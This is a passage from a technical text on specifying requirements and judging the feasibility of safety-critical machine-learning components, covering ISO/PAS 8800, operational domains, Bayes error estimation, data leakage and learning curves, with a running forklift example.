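Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through both kinds in an example published by BSI, the British standards body. ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. The example uses the same stop-sign detector and sets three safety requirements. The detector must find the sign in 95% of frames, rarely report a sign that isn't there, and place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

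Hawkins combines these into a single requirement that the model have a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score summarises how many of the real signs a model finds, how many of its reports are correct, and how well its boxes fit. But a model can pass it and still fail one of the original requirements. Suppose a detector finds 92% of the signs, with perfect boxes and no false alarms. Its average precision of 0.92 is above the threshold, but it misses 8% of the signs, more than the 5% the safety requirement allows.

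Hawkins recognizes that the combined score needs support, and asks developers to justify that the threshold satisfies all three safety requirements. Kurzidem and colleagues consider the score unsuitable because it can obscure dangerous errors, and prefer to count missed people and false alarms directly. They seem right about pass marks, since an engineer can trace a limit on missed people back to a collision. A combined score is more useful for choosing among models that already meet every separate limit.

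The wording of a requirement matters as well as the choice of measure. In the BSI example, where there is no stop sign, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this permits a false alarm in 98% of frames. Paterson and colleagues express the same requirement clearly, as a false-alarm probability below 1% in each frame. Most engineers would guess what Hawkins meant, but engineers can misread a requirement without realising it, as the programmers of the overheated chemical reactor did.

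### Human vision as the standard

Engineers also have to decide how much fog or blur the detector must cope with. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-Learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) proposed basing this requirement on measured human performance. If a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the machine's either.

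*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Marsso, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2022) uses human performance to set requirements for image recognition models. About 2,000 people took part in experiments on recognising images altered in eight common ways, and the researchers used the results to work out how far each alteration could go before it affected human performance. Within that range, they set separate requirements that the model stay as accurate as it was on the original images and that it keep giving the same answers. When they checked 13 existing image classifiers, they found weaknesses that other testing methods had missed.

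For the forklift, engineers could show workers increasingly blurred images of people in aisles and find the level of blur at which the workers begin to make mistakes. The detector would have to work at least up to that level. This is better than a range chosen because it sounded reasonable, and anyone can repeat the experiment. The same method would improve the BSI example, in which the detector must be as good as a competent driver at spotting stop signs in fog. The chosen model kept its required score until simulated haze reached 0.5 on the test's scale. The developers would have to test drivers on the same images to know whether 0.5 is enough.

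Human vision is a poor standard for some conditions. People see badly in the dark, but a forklift that drives in the dark still has to avoid hitting anyone, and a laser scanner may make that possible. An experiment on single images also doesn't show how many missed encounters per hour are tolerable, so engineers still need the error budget for that.

### From the model to the data

In the third stage of AMLAS, developers turn the model's requirements into requirements on the data, under four headings. The table shows what Hawkins requires for stop signs and a possible counterpart for the forklift.

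| Heading | Stop signs | Forklift |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images like those from the vehicle's own camera, showing only signs used on UK roads | Images from the height of the forklift's camera, in working warehouses |
| Completeness | Every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage | Every combination of pose, clothing, light and obstruction |
| Accuracy | Boxes that contain the whole sign, even if something partly hides it | Boxes that include a person's legs behind a pallet |
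| Balance | Equal numbers of each type of sign | Many crouching people, though they are rare in use |

Labelling rules can directly affect safety. Hawkins and colleagues point out that if a detector must place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position, the people who label the images need to know which part of the body marks that position. They suggest the part nearest the road. For the forklift, it should be the part nearest the vehicle, because an outstretched foot could be half a metre closer than a label on the chest indicates.

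As an example of poor balance, they cite a model for predicting acute kidney failure, whose makers had reported excellent accuracy. Men made up 93.6% of the patients in its training data, although doctors would use it for women too.

Completeness is much harder to achieve. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. The example's dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign. Spread evenly, they would provide about 30 images for each combination, which is less than one for each type of sign. Some combinations can't occur, but real images cluster in ordinary weather, so many of the possible ones would still have no images. The dataset had too few images of heavy rain. The developers added artificial images, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple formulas for fog, and checked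 a random sample of the AI-made images.

The images came from German roads, so the developers also had to remove signs that Britain doesn't use. Written data requirements gave them a reason to look for both problems, which a team that had just downloaded a large set of traffic signs might have missed.

### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most detailed official guidance on these steps for aircraft and air traffic control. Its March 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist or work with people. Applicants first describe how people will use the system, who does which task, and the conditions in which the system will operate. They then write safety, security, functional and monitoring requirements for the learned component, and trace its operating conditions back to those of the whole system. They also specify the quality of the data,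 including its source, its labelling and how well it represents the intended use.

This is close to AMLAS, but EASA puts more emphasis on feedback from developers to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment. Developers often create new requirements while preparing data or training the model, and EASA wants them to report these. Suppose the forklift's data team leaves out images darker than 50 lux because nobody can label them reliably. The detector then has a new limit, and the vehicle's engineers need to know about it so they can make the forklift stop in the dark. ISO/PAS 8800 has a similar rule for components that meet their requirements in only some conditions.

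EASA doesn't specify tools or processes for achieving its objectives, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes the choice of method as an open question. The rules are also still developing. EASA (2026) reports that it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and published a draft of the next concept paper in June 2026. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations with no person present.

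### Four meanings of the operational domain

Every limit on the detector's errors applies within an operational domain. Strictly, this term means the intended operating conditions, but in practice it can also mean the conditions that engineers have written down, those their data cover, or those the system can recognise while running. The table shows how these can differ for the forklift.

| Condition | Intended? | Written down? | Covered by data? | Recognisable in use? |
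|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim light in the loading bay | Yes | Yes | Barely | Yes, with a light sensor |
| Mist from the cold-store door | Yes | No | No | Perhaps, from low contrast |
| A worker in a grey padded suit | Yes | Yes, as "any person" | No | No |
| Rain in the outdoor yard | No | Yes, as excluded | No | Yes, from the forklift's location |

Each mismatch calls for a different response. Engineers can collect more images from the loading bay, add mist to the written domain, and program the forklift to stop at the door to the yard. The grey suit is the most dangerous case, because the forklift can't respond to a person it hasn't detected. Before release, the engineers have to collect images of people in such suits, change the suits, or keep the forklift out of the cold store.

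EASA distinguishes the "operational domain" of the whole system from the "operational design domain" of the learned component. The component's domain includes details that matter only to the model, such as image blur from a vibrating camera. It can be narrower than the system's domain if the model works well enough in only some conditions. It can also be wider in a few respects, because training on a broader range sometimes improves performance within the narrower range.

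The limits can also depend on one another. At 2 m/s, the forklift needs 4.4 metres to avoid a person on a dry floor and 7 metres on a wet one. If the detector is reliable only up to 5 metres, that speed is inside the domain only when the floor is dry. Separate lists of permitted speeds and floor conditions would not show this dependence.

### Deriving the domain from data

Experts usually define the operational domain early in a project, before anyone knows which conditions will matter. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to derive it afterwards from recorded conditions.

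Each recorded condition, such as a combination of speed and altitude, is a point xᵢ. The method gives any new condition x a score between 0 and 1 for its closeness to that point. With a single measurement, the score is

αᵢ(x) = e^(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2s²)

where s sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The method chooses the widths from the spacing of the data, then combines the scores of all N points:

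α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two points give scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest give zero, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. A condition belongs to the domain if its total reaches a threshold. Engineers use held-back recorded conditions to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar conditions. If they know that some conditions lie outside the domain, the method narrows the influence of nearby points until those conditions score close to zero.

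Christensen and colleagues tested the method on research versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system from the same family as ACAS Xu. The correct domain was already known, so they could check the result. They used 622,110 recorded states for the part that gives vertical advice and 385,925 for the part that gives horizontal advice, then tried a million new conditions on each.

More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were inside the correct domain. If it had accepted every condition, the figure would have been only 79% for the vertical part and 74% for the horizontal part. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of conditions like the recorded ones, the method accepted only 59% and 46% of the test conditions that belonged to the domain, because the recordings did not cover large parts of it.

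In another test, the researchers removed a region from the vertical domain. A simpler method, which encloses the data in the tightest boundary without dents or holes, wrongly accepted 55% of points from the missing region. The new method accepted 4%, and 0.6% after the researchers gave it examples of excluded points.

This is good evidence that the method can describe where data exist, and leaving out unfamiliar conditions errs on the side of caution. But Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that dense data don't make a condition safe. If forklift drivers regularly take a blind corner too fast, the recordings will place that corner, at that speed, inside the domain. The method is also limited to the measurements engineers chose. If nobody recorded clothing colour, the method can't reveal that grey suits are missing from the data.

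It seems most useful for checking the domain that experts have written. If the experts include a condition that is missing from the data, the team needs more data or a narrower domain. Somebody should also ask whether any condition that appears in the data but not in the experts' domain is safe.

### A domain narrowed after release

Developers may have to narrow a system's domain after it goes into service. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to operate on city streets.

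The limit was much broader than the problem, because most stretches of freeway have no construction closure. A narrower rule against entering closures would work only if the cars could recognise them, and these cars had apparently failed to recognise the closure or to respond correctly. But a car can tell from its map whether it is on a freeway. When a system can't reliably recognise a dangerous condition, its operators may have to exclude a larger set of conditions that it can recognise.

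The case also shows why an average isn't enough. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. That figure can be correct even if the cars handle freeway closures badly, because closures make up a tiny part of the distance. A requirement specific to closures would have given the developers a separate result to check before release.

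### Who can judge a specification complete

Each of these requirements could be precise and still omit a condition that leads to an injury. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that domain experts review the requirements, or that developers simulate a system that meets them and check whether it has accidents. Simulation can reveal that a detection distance is too short, but it is less likely to reveal that the requirements omit a kind of clothing, because the people who wrote them often also decide what goes into the simulator.

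EASA also relies on expert review and asks applicants to involve the system's future users in planning and design. In a warehouse, for example, the people who load pallets may know that workers crawl under racks to retrieve fallen goods, something an engineer might never think of. But users know the work as it is now and may not foresee how people will behave around a driverless vehicle.

Kurzidem and colleagues consider a complete specification infeasible at the start of a project, and extend theirs as they find situations that the detector handles badly. This is sensible in a laboratory where failing to detect a person harms no one. Once the forklift is in use, however, developers may add a situation to the specification only after it has led to an injury.

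If several teams write data requirements independently, as the National Academies propose, comparing their lists can give a rough estimate of how many conditions they all missed. Suppose one team lists 40 conditions that affect detection, another lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40 conditions, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all relevant conditions, there are 50 in total, since 30 is 60% of 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing.

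This estimate assumes that one team finding a condition doesn't make the other team more likely to find it. Real teams will both think of darkness and both overlook something obscure, so their lists will overlap more than the assumption allows, and the estimate of missing conditions will be too low. Two teams of camera engineers who trained at the same university might produce nearly identical lists and conclude that they had forgotten nothing. A company would learn more by having forklift drivers, cold-store workers and an accident investigator write one of the lists.

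## Whether the inputs contain the answer

A specification can be precise and complete but still impossible to meet. Suppose the forklift's camera records a worker's grey suit and the racks behind it as exactly the same shade. The image then looks the same as one of the empty aisle, so no detector that uses only these images can find the worker.

Here the task is infeasible because the inputs do not determine the answer. A task can also be infeasible because no current method can extract an answer that the inputs do determine, as in the earlier example of factoring a very large number. Finally, developers may have a component that works but be unable to show that it does. For the forklift, whether developers can show that the component meets the limit of one dangerous miss in ten million encounters depends on how much test evidence they can collect.

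If the inputs lack the information a task requires, developers have to add an input, such as a laser scanner, or change the task. A better algorithm may overcome the limits of current methods, and more testing may supply missing evidence, but neither adds information to the inputs. Because missing information and a weak method both lead to a disappointing error rate, teams can easily mistake the first for the second and spend months trying larger networks.

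A larger network can't make up for information missing from its inputs. If two patients have identical records but one dies and the other recovers, a model given only the records has to make the same prediction for both, so it is wrong about one of them. More training can improve its estimate of what share of such patients die, but it still can't distinguish those who will die from those who will recover.

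### Impossible tasks

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) sorts 283 reported failures of AI and other data-driven systems by cause. Many came from poor engineering, but some happened because the system had been given a task that no system could do.

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" calls a task conceptually impossible if there is no plausible connection between the data and the thing to be predicted. Its example is inferring from a person's face whether they are a criminal. Researchers at Harrisburg University announced in 2020 that they could do this "with no racial bias". Critics replied in an open letter that the only plausible link between appearance and criminality is bias in who gets labelled a criminal.

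A task is practically impossible if the target is real but nobody has data that measure it. Raji and colleagues suggest that many predictive policing tools "arguably" attempt such a task, because they need accurate records of when and where crimes occur. Victims report some crimes more often than others, and police find more crime where they patrol more. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a year, and the police record 40 in the district they patrol heavily and 10 in the other. A model trained on these records will predict four times as much drug crime in the heavily patrolled district. Testing will not reveal the error, because the test data come from the same records.

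Whether a task is practically impossible can depend on what data the developer has. Health records in the United States are often fragmented and designed for billing, and Raji and colleagues think this has made several medical tasks practically impossible there. A developer with complete records might be able to do the same tasks.

The feasibility of emotion recognition is disputed. Critics say developers use crude categories of emotion and wrongly assume that expressions mean the same thing in every culture. But a smile surely carries some information about a person's mood, even if people also smile out of politeness. Detecting smiles is feasible, but reliably detecting happiness from the same images may not be. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that arguments for impossibility sometimes rest on contested philosophical or moral grounds, and may need support from evidence of actual failures.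 For most disputed tasks, it seems more useful to ask how much information the inputs carry than whether the task is possible at all.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Social scientists have tested this directly for predictions about people's lives. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition that used data from a long-running study of families with children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers had surveyed each family at the child's birth and at ages one, three, five and nine, which produced 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families.

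The organisers asked researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, whether the household suffered material hardship, whether it was evicted, whether the main caregiver lost a job, and whether the main caregiver took part in job training. Participants built their models using the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes no participant had seen. 160 teams made valid submissions.

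The score was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best submissions scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They did only slightly better than a simple model with four inputs. Three of the inputs described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine.

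Ordinary accuracy would have made the results look much better. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes*, only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted, so a model that predicted no evictions would be correct about 94% of the time.

### Competing explanations for the poor predictions

Researchers had published more than 750 articles using these data, yet the predictions were poor. Salganik and colleagues offered three possible explanations. Social scientists may understand less than they think. Prediction may be a bad measure of understanding, since a researcher can describe the wealth gap between black and white Americans without being able to predict any individual's wealth. Or existing theories may be correct but incomplete, because they don't explain why lives are hard to predict.

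An engineer would also want to know whether the necessary information was missing or the models had failed to use it. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate the two:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people whose inputs are identical. Learning error is the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for people with the same inputs. Better training can reduce only the learning error.

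They interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades, on a scale from 1 to 4, were far from the winning model's predictions. One boy, Charles, had a predicted average of 3.15 but reported 1.75, because that term he was taking online classes in the basement and often played video games instead. A girl called Bella did badly after her father died. Both events happened after the age-nine survey, so no variable could have recorded them. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning when she was young, which the survey didn't cover. Hennessey had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but they fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out.

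These interviews are good evidence that important information was missing, but they can't show how much of the error it caused, because most teenagers with bad grades could probably name some event that explains them. Learning error may also have been large. The teams had grades for at most 2,121 children, and even if every variable were a yes-or-no question, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible sets of answers. Lundberg and colleagues point out a trade-off. Adding questions about neighbours and family fights would reduce the irreducible error but also give the model more variables to learn about from the same number of children.

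Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, predicted 484 outcomes from the same study to test whether the organisers had simply picked six unpredictable ones. They used up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes, the selected models did no better than predicting the average. The median gain over a model with a single input was 0.01. Some outcomes were much more predictable, such as height at 15, with an R² of 0.62, but a model given only the child's sex and relative height at nine did almost as well.

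This mostly rules out an unlucky choice of outcomes. It doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the analysis used established methods and only 2,121 families. Cantrell and colleagues note that newer models, including ones pretrained on many different data tables, might do better.

Other research suggests that the choice of inputs can matter more than the amount of data. Cantrell and colleagues cite a study of births and adoptions in which a small survey gave better predictions than a large government register, mainly because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, which surveys rarely include. A team with poor results might therefore learn more from adding one well-chosen question than from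 surveying another thousand families.

### Bayes error

For tasks with two possible answers, the counterpart of irreducible error is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach with the given inputs. Let η(x) be the probability that the answer is "yes" for a case with inputs x. The best classifier says yes when η(x) is above one half and no when it is below, so it is wrong with probability η(x) or 1 − η(x), whichever is smaller. Averaged over all cases, this gives

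Bayes error = E[min(η(x), 1 − η(x))]

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will develop a complication, and its records divide them into three groups.

| Share of patients | Risk of complication | Best prediction | Errors, as a share of all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | No | 0.50 × 0.02 = 1% |
| 30% | 30% | No | 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% |
| 20% | 90% | Yes | 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% |

The Bayes error is 12%, so no model can be more than 88% accurate with these records. If the specification requires 95% accuracy, the project is infeasible, no matter how many patients the hospital adds to the training data.

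Now suppose a new blood test splits the middle group. Two thirds of its patients turn out to have a risk of 2%, and one third have a risk of 86%. The average risk in the group is still 30%, but the best classifier can now say no to the first set of patients and yes to the second. Its errors in the middle group fall from 9% of all patients to

0.20 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.14 = 1.8%

The Bayes error is now 1% + 1.8% + 2% = 4.8%. A target of 95% has become possible, but only if the model adds no more than 0.2 percentage points of error.

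Most of the original error came from the 30% of patients whose outcome was least certain. A blood test that divided the low-risk group more finely could remove at most one percentage point of error. A team that finds which cases contribute most to the Bayes error therefore learns where a new measurement would help.

Bayes error counts every mistake equally, which may not suit a safety requirement. Of all patients, 28% develop the complication. If a model using the original records flags both the middle-risk and high-risk groups, it misses only the 1% of all patients who are in the low-risk group but develop the complication. It therefore finds about 96% of the complications, so a requirement to find 95% is feasible without the blood test. But the model flags half of all patients, and nearly half of those flags are false alarms. Before declaring a task infeasible, developers need to know which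 mistakes the specification limits.

### Estimating the limit from nearest neighbours

In practice nobody knows η(x), so developers have to estimate the Bayes error from data. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) built a tool called Snoopy to do this before a team pays for full development, and described it in *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*. They had often seen people expect very high accuracy from data too noisy to allow it.

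Snoopy relies on a result that Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published in 1967. Suppose a classifier gives each new case the same answer as the most similar case in the training data. With enough data, the two cases have almost the same inputs and therefore the same probability η of a yes. Their answers differ with probability 2η(1 − η), which is at least the smaller of η and 1 − η, and at most twice as large. If R is the error rate of this nearest-neighbour classifier with unlimited data, then for two classes

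R / (1 + √(1 − 2R)) ≤ Bayes error ≤ R

For the hospital's original records, R is about 18.2%, so the Bayes error must lie between 10.1% and 18.2%. The hospital could therefore rule out 95% accuracy without knowing the risk in any group. Adding the blood test lowers R to about 8.8% and the lower limit to 4.6%, so 95% accuracy is no longer ruled out.

It is harder to find the most similar case among photographs or pieces of text. Two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. Snoopy therefore uses networks that other developers have already trained, which convert an image or text into a list of numbers that reflects its content. It works as follows:

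1. The user supplies a labelled dataset and a target accuracy.
2. Snoopy converts the data with a range of pretrained networks.
3. For each network, it measures the nearest-neighbour error on test cases and calculates the lower limit.
4. It takes the smallest of these limits as its estimate of the Bayes error.
5. It reports the target as realistic if the estimate is no higher than the error the target allows, and as unrealistic otherwise.

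Snoopy can take the smallest value because converting the data can lose information but never add any, so a network that discards useful detail makes the task look harder than it is.

Renggli and colleagues tested Snoopy on three image datasets and three sets of written reviews. They replaced 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels with random ones, which raises the Bayes error by an amount they could calculate. For example, if a fifth of the labels in a dataset with 100 classes are random, no model can match more than 80.2% of them. Snoopy's estimates were mostly at least as good as those from training models, and usually took far less time. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Snoopy took about 16 minutes on one graphics processor, while training a strong network once took almost ten hours. Snoopy was slightly less accurate than a simple trained model on two sets of film reviews,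 and it took about eight and a half hours on a much larger set of Yelp reviews.

Snoopy may wrongly classify a feasible target as unrealistic if the dataset is too small or every pretrained network discards something important. It may also classify an infeasible target as realistic because it estimates only a lower limit on the error, though Renggli and colleagues did not see this happen in their experiments. Those experiments tested wrong labels rather than missing inputs. The theory covers both, but there is less evidence that Snoopy will work when an input may be missing, such as when a hospital suspects it needs a new blood test.

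### Checking the estimators

Nobody knows the true Bayes error of a real dataset, so estimates of it are hard to check. In *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) randomized the labels in steps, from none to all of them. They knew how the Bayes error should rise at each step, so they could check whether an estimator followed it. They compared seven estimators on the six datasets used to test Snoopy. The table gives the scores for the nearest-neighbour method. A score of 0 means the estimates always stayed within the range known to be possible, and random guessing scores 1.

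| Dataset | Score as a lower limit | Score as an upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| SST2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Yelp (reviews with star ratings) | 0.03 | 0.38 |

The method gives much better lower limits than upper limits, and does better on images than on film reviews. Its good score on Yelp may be misleading, because even the best known model for that dataset had an error rate of 27.8%. The true Bayes error could be almost anything below that, so a poor estimate could easily go unnoticed. No estimator was best at both limits. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best settings and pretrained network for each dataset afterwards.

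In *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025) tested how much data such estimates need by simulating two-class problems with known Bayes error. They wanted 95% of an estimator's errors to fall within a range less than five percentage points wide. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate overall, but to meet this target they needed at least 1,000 examples of each class, and 2,500 with only four input variables. If a disease affects 1% of patients, a hospital would need records from about 100,000 patients to have 1,000 with the disease.

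A range of five percentage points can distinguish a Bayes error of 12% from a target of 5%, which is the best use of these methods. They don't help with the forklift's limit of one miss in ten million encounters. A Bayes error of one in 10,000 would be a thousand times too high, but no estimator could distinguish it from zero with a few thousand images.

### Estimates from people's disagreement

Another approach doesn't use the inputs at all. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, start from soft labels, which give the probability of a yes for each case instead of a plain yes or no. They take the smaller of this probability and its complement for each case, and average the results. Suppose ten doctors examine four X-rays, and 9, 6, 2 and 10 of them see pneumonia. The estimate is

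(0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0) / 4 = 17.5%

If the soft labels are correct, 1,000 cases are enough to estimate the Bayes error to within about 2.1 percentage points with 95% confidence. The estimate uses only the labels, so it doesn't matter how complicated the images are, and the hospital doesn't have to share them.

Correct soft labels are hard to get, however. Ishida and colleagues applied the method to CIFAR-10, using answers from about 50 people for each photograph, and a modern network's error rate was lower than the estimated Bayes error, which should be impossible. This was probably because the people had a harder task than the makers of the dataset. The makers had found the images by searching for terms such as "cat" and then shrunk them, whereas these people had to name the object from the tiny version. When the researchers scored the network against these people's answers instead of the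 original labels, its error was no longer below the estimate.

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, try to correct distorted soft labels. Even calibrated labels can give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error. Labels are calibrated when, for example, about 70% of the cases given a probability of 70% are a yes. Suppose half of the patients are ill, and the doctors give every patient a 50% probability of being ill. These labels are perfectly calibrated, but they lead to an estimated Bayes error of 50%, even if the X-rays show exactly who is ill and the true error is 0.

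Their solution needs one actual outcome for each case and assumes the doctors have ranked the cases correctly, even if their percentages are wrong. Isotonic calibration, a standard procedure, then adjusts the percentages to fit the outcomes without changing the order. Ushio and colleagues proved that the resulting estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of cases grows.

The ranking assumption is a strong one in medicine. If X-rays contain signs of disease that doctors can't see, the doctors may rank patients wrongly, and the estimate will be too high. A hospital might then abandon a feasible project. Soft labels are more reliable evidence when people are very good at the task, such as recognising a person in a clear photograph.

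### Why a promising pilot can mislead

A team can run a pilot instead of estimating a limit, by training a model on a small dataset. If the model reaches the target on fair test data, the inputs must contain enough information. But the test data may include information that won't be available when the system is in use.

Leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches the model. The CIFAR-10 test set, for example, contains exact and near copies of training images. Ishida and colleagues found that a network's error rose slightly on a version of the test set without the copies, and much more on a newly collected test set. Leakage can also come from the timing of records. A model meant to predict infections will seem to do so in advance if its input records include antibiotics that doctors prescribed after the diagnosis.

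Teams can leak test information just by trying many models and reporting the best result. Suppose 340 models guess at random on the same 100 yes-or-no cases. On average they will get about 50% right, but the best will probably score around 64%. Cantrell and colleagues had up to 340 combinations of methods for each outcome, so they chose the best combination on one part of the data and measured its performance on another.

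A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer in the pilot data for a reason unrelated to the task. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe one in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third. About 34% of the X-rays from one of the training systems showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so knowing which system an X-ray came from helped predict the diagnosis. Ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Networks could identify the system for more than 99.9% of the X-rays, partly from details such as the markers that technicians place at the edge of the image.

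A Bayes error estimate doesn't protect a team from this mistake. Snoopy might match an X-ray with others from the same hospital, find that their labels usually agree, and report that a high target is realistic. That would be correct for the pilot data, but the estimate describes only the cases in the dataset, including their hospital markings, so it can't show whether the target is realistic at a hospital with different markings.

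Such faults can persist well after the pilot. Raji and colleagues describe a model that the software company Epic supplied to hundreds of hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers tested it and found that its risk estimates were poorly calibrated for hospitals other than those where it was developed.

Developers can look for shortcuts by removing the part of the input that ought to matter. If a network still detects pneumonia after they black out the lungs, it must be using something else. This works only for shortcuts that somebody suspects. Testing the pilot model at a hospital that supplied no training data can also reveal unsuspected ones, as long as the new hospital doesn't share them. The X-ray researchers needed only 3,807 images from the third hospital system to see the drop in performance, while they had more than 150,000 from the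 other two.

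## Whether enough data and test evidence can be collected

A project can fail for lack of data even when the inputs contain the information needed to predict the correct output. Developers need enough training data for the model to reach the required performance and enough test data to demonstrate it. When safety requirements are strict, the test data are usually harder to get.

### Learning curves

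To draw a learning curve, developers train the same kind of model on datasets of increasing size, repeat the training several times at each size, and measure the average error on examples kept out of training. The error often falls roughly according to a power law:

error ≈ e∞ + c × n^(−β)

Here n is the number of training examples, and the floor e∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The floor is never below the Bayes error, and it is higher if the chosen kind of model cannot represent the best answer. The rest of the error is removable. Its size depends on c, and β sets how fast it shrinks as n grows. Halving the removable error takes four times as much data if β is 0.5 and nearly six times as much if β is 0.4.

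*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives one reason why progress is so slow. The error can follow a power law when the learner has to work through a long tail of rare situations. If each step of learning instead removed a fixed share of the remaining uncertainty, the error would fall exponentially, which is much faster. But other mechanisms also produce power-law curves, so developers can't conclude from a slow curve that rare situations are the cause.

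The National Academies advise designers to consider how accuracy changes with the amount of data when they choose an accuracy target, and to weigh the cost of more data against the cost of handling the machine learning component's errors elsewhere in the system.

### A pilot for the forklift

Suppose the forklift's makers want a detector that misses at most 1.2% of people in individual frames. In a pilot, they train it on 2,500, 10,000 and 40,000 images and measure miss rates of 3%, 2% and 1.5%. Each fourfold increase in data halves the distance to 1%, so the results fit

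miss rate ≈ 0.01 + n^(−0.5)

To reach 1.2%, the second term has to fall to 0.002, which takes 250,000 images. The table shows how the number of images changes if the floor is slightly different and the rest of the curve stays the same.

| Error floor | Miss rate with 40,000 images | Images needed to reach 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 1.4% | 111,000 |
| 1.0% | 1.5% | 250,000 |
| 1.1% | 1.6% | 1,000,000 |
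| 1.2% | 1.7% | No number is enough |

The pilot can't show which row is right. If the makers test the detector on 2,000 people, the margin of error on a miss rate of 1.5% is about half a percentage point. To measure it to within 0.05 points, they would have to test more than 200,000 people, about the same as the number of images they planned to collect for training.

### How reliable the forecasts are

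Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, found the same problem in real datasets. One image classifier needed about 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. They fitted four types of curve to its results on up to 600,000 images. The curves' predictions of accuracy at 900,000 images were off by 1 to 6 percentage points, but their estimates of how many images the classifier needed to reach 67% were off by 120,000 to 310,000. Learning curves are nearly flat by this stage, so a small error in predicted accuracy produces a large error in the estimated amount of data.

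The power law usually underestimated how much data was needed. When the researchers started with a tenth of the images and allowed only one round of collection, its estimates led them to collect as little as 43% of what was needed. They recommend collecting in up to five rounds, refitting the curve after each, and aiming above the real target by a margin learned from an earlier project. In simulations of this approach, three of the four curves led to collecting between 1.03 and 2.5 times the data needed.

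Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested forecasts of how much driving data a network needs, using up to 8,192 hours of driving. The network used camera images to predict the path a human driver would take over the next three seconds. They fitted curves to the results from up to 2,048 hours, then used the curves to forecast how many hours the network would need to match its accuracy with 8,192 hours.

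| Manoeuvre | Forecast hours | Actual hours |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 4,793 | 8,192 |
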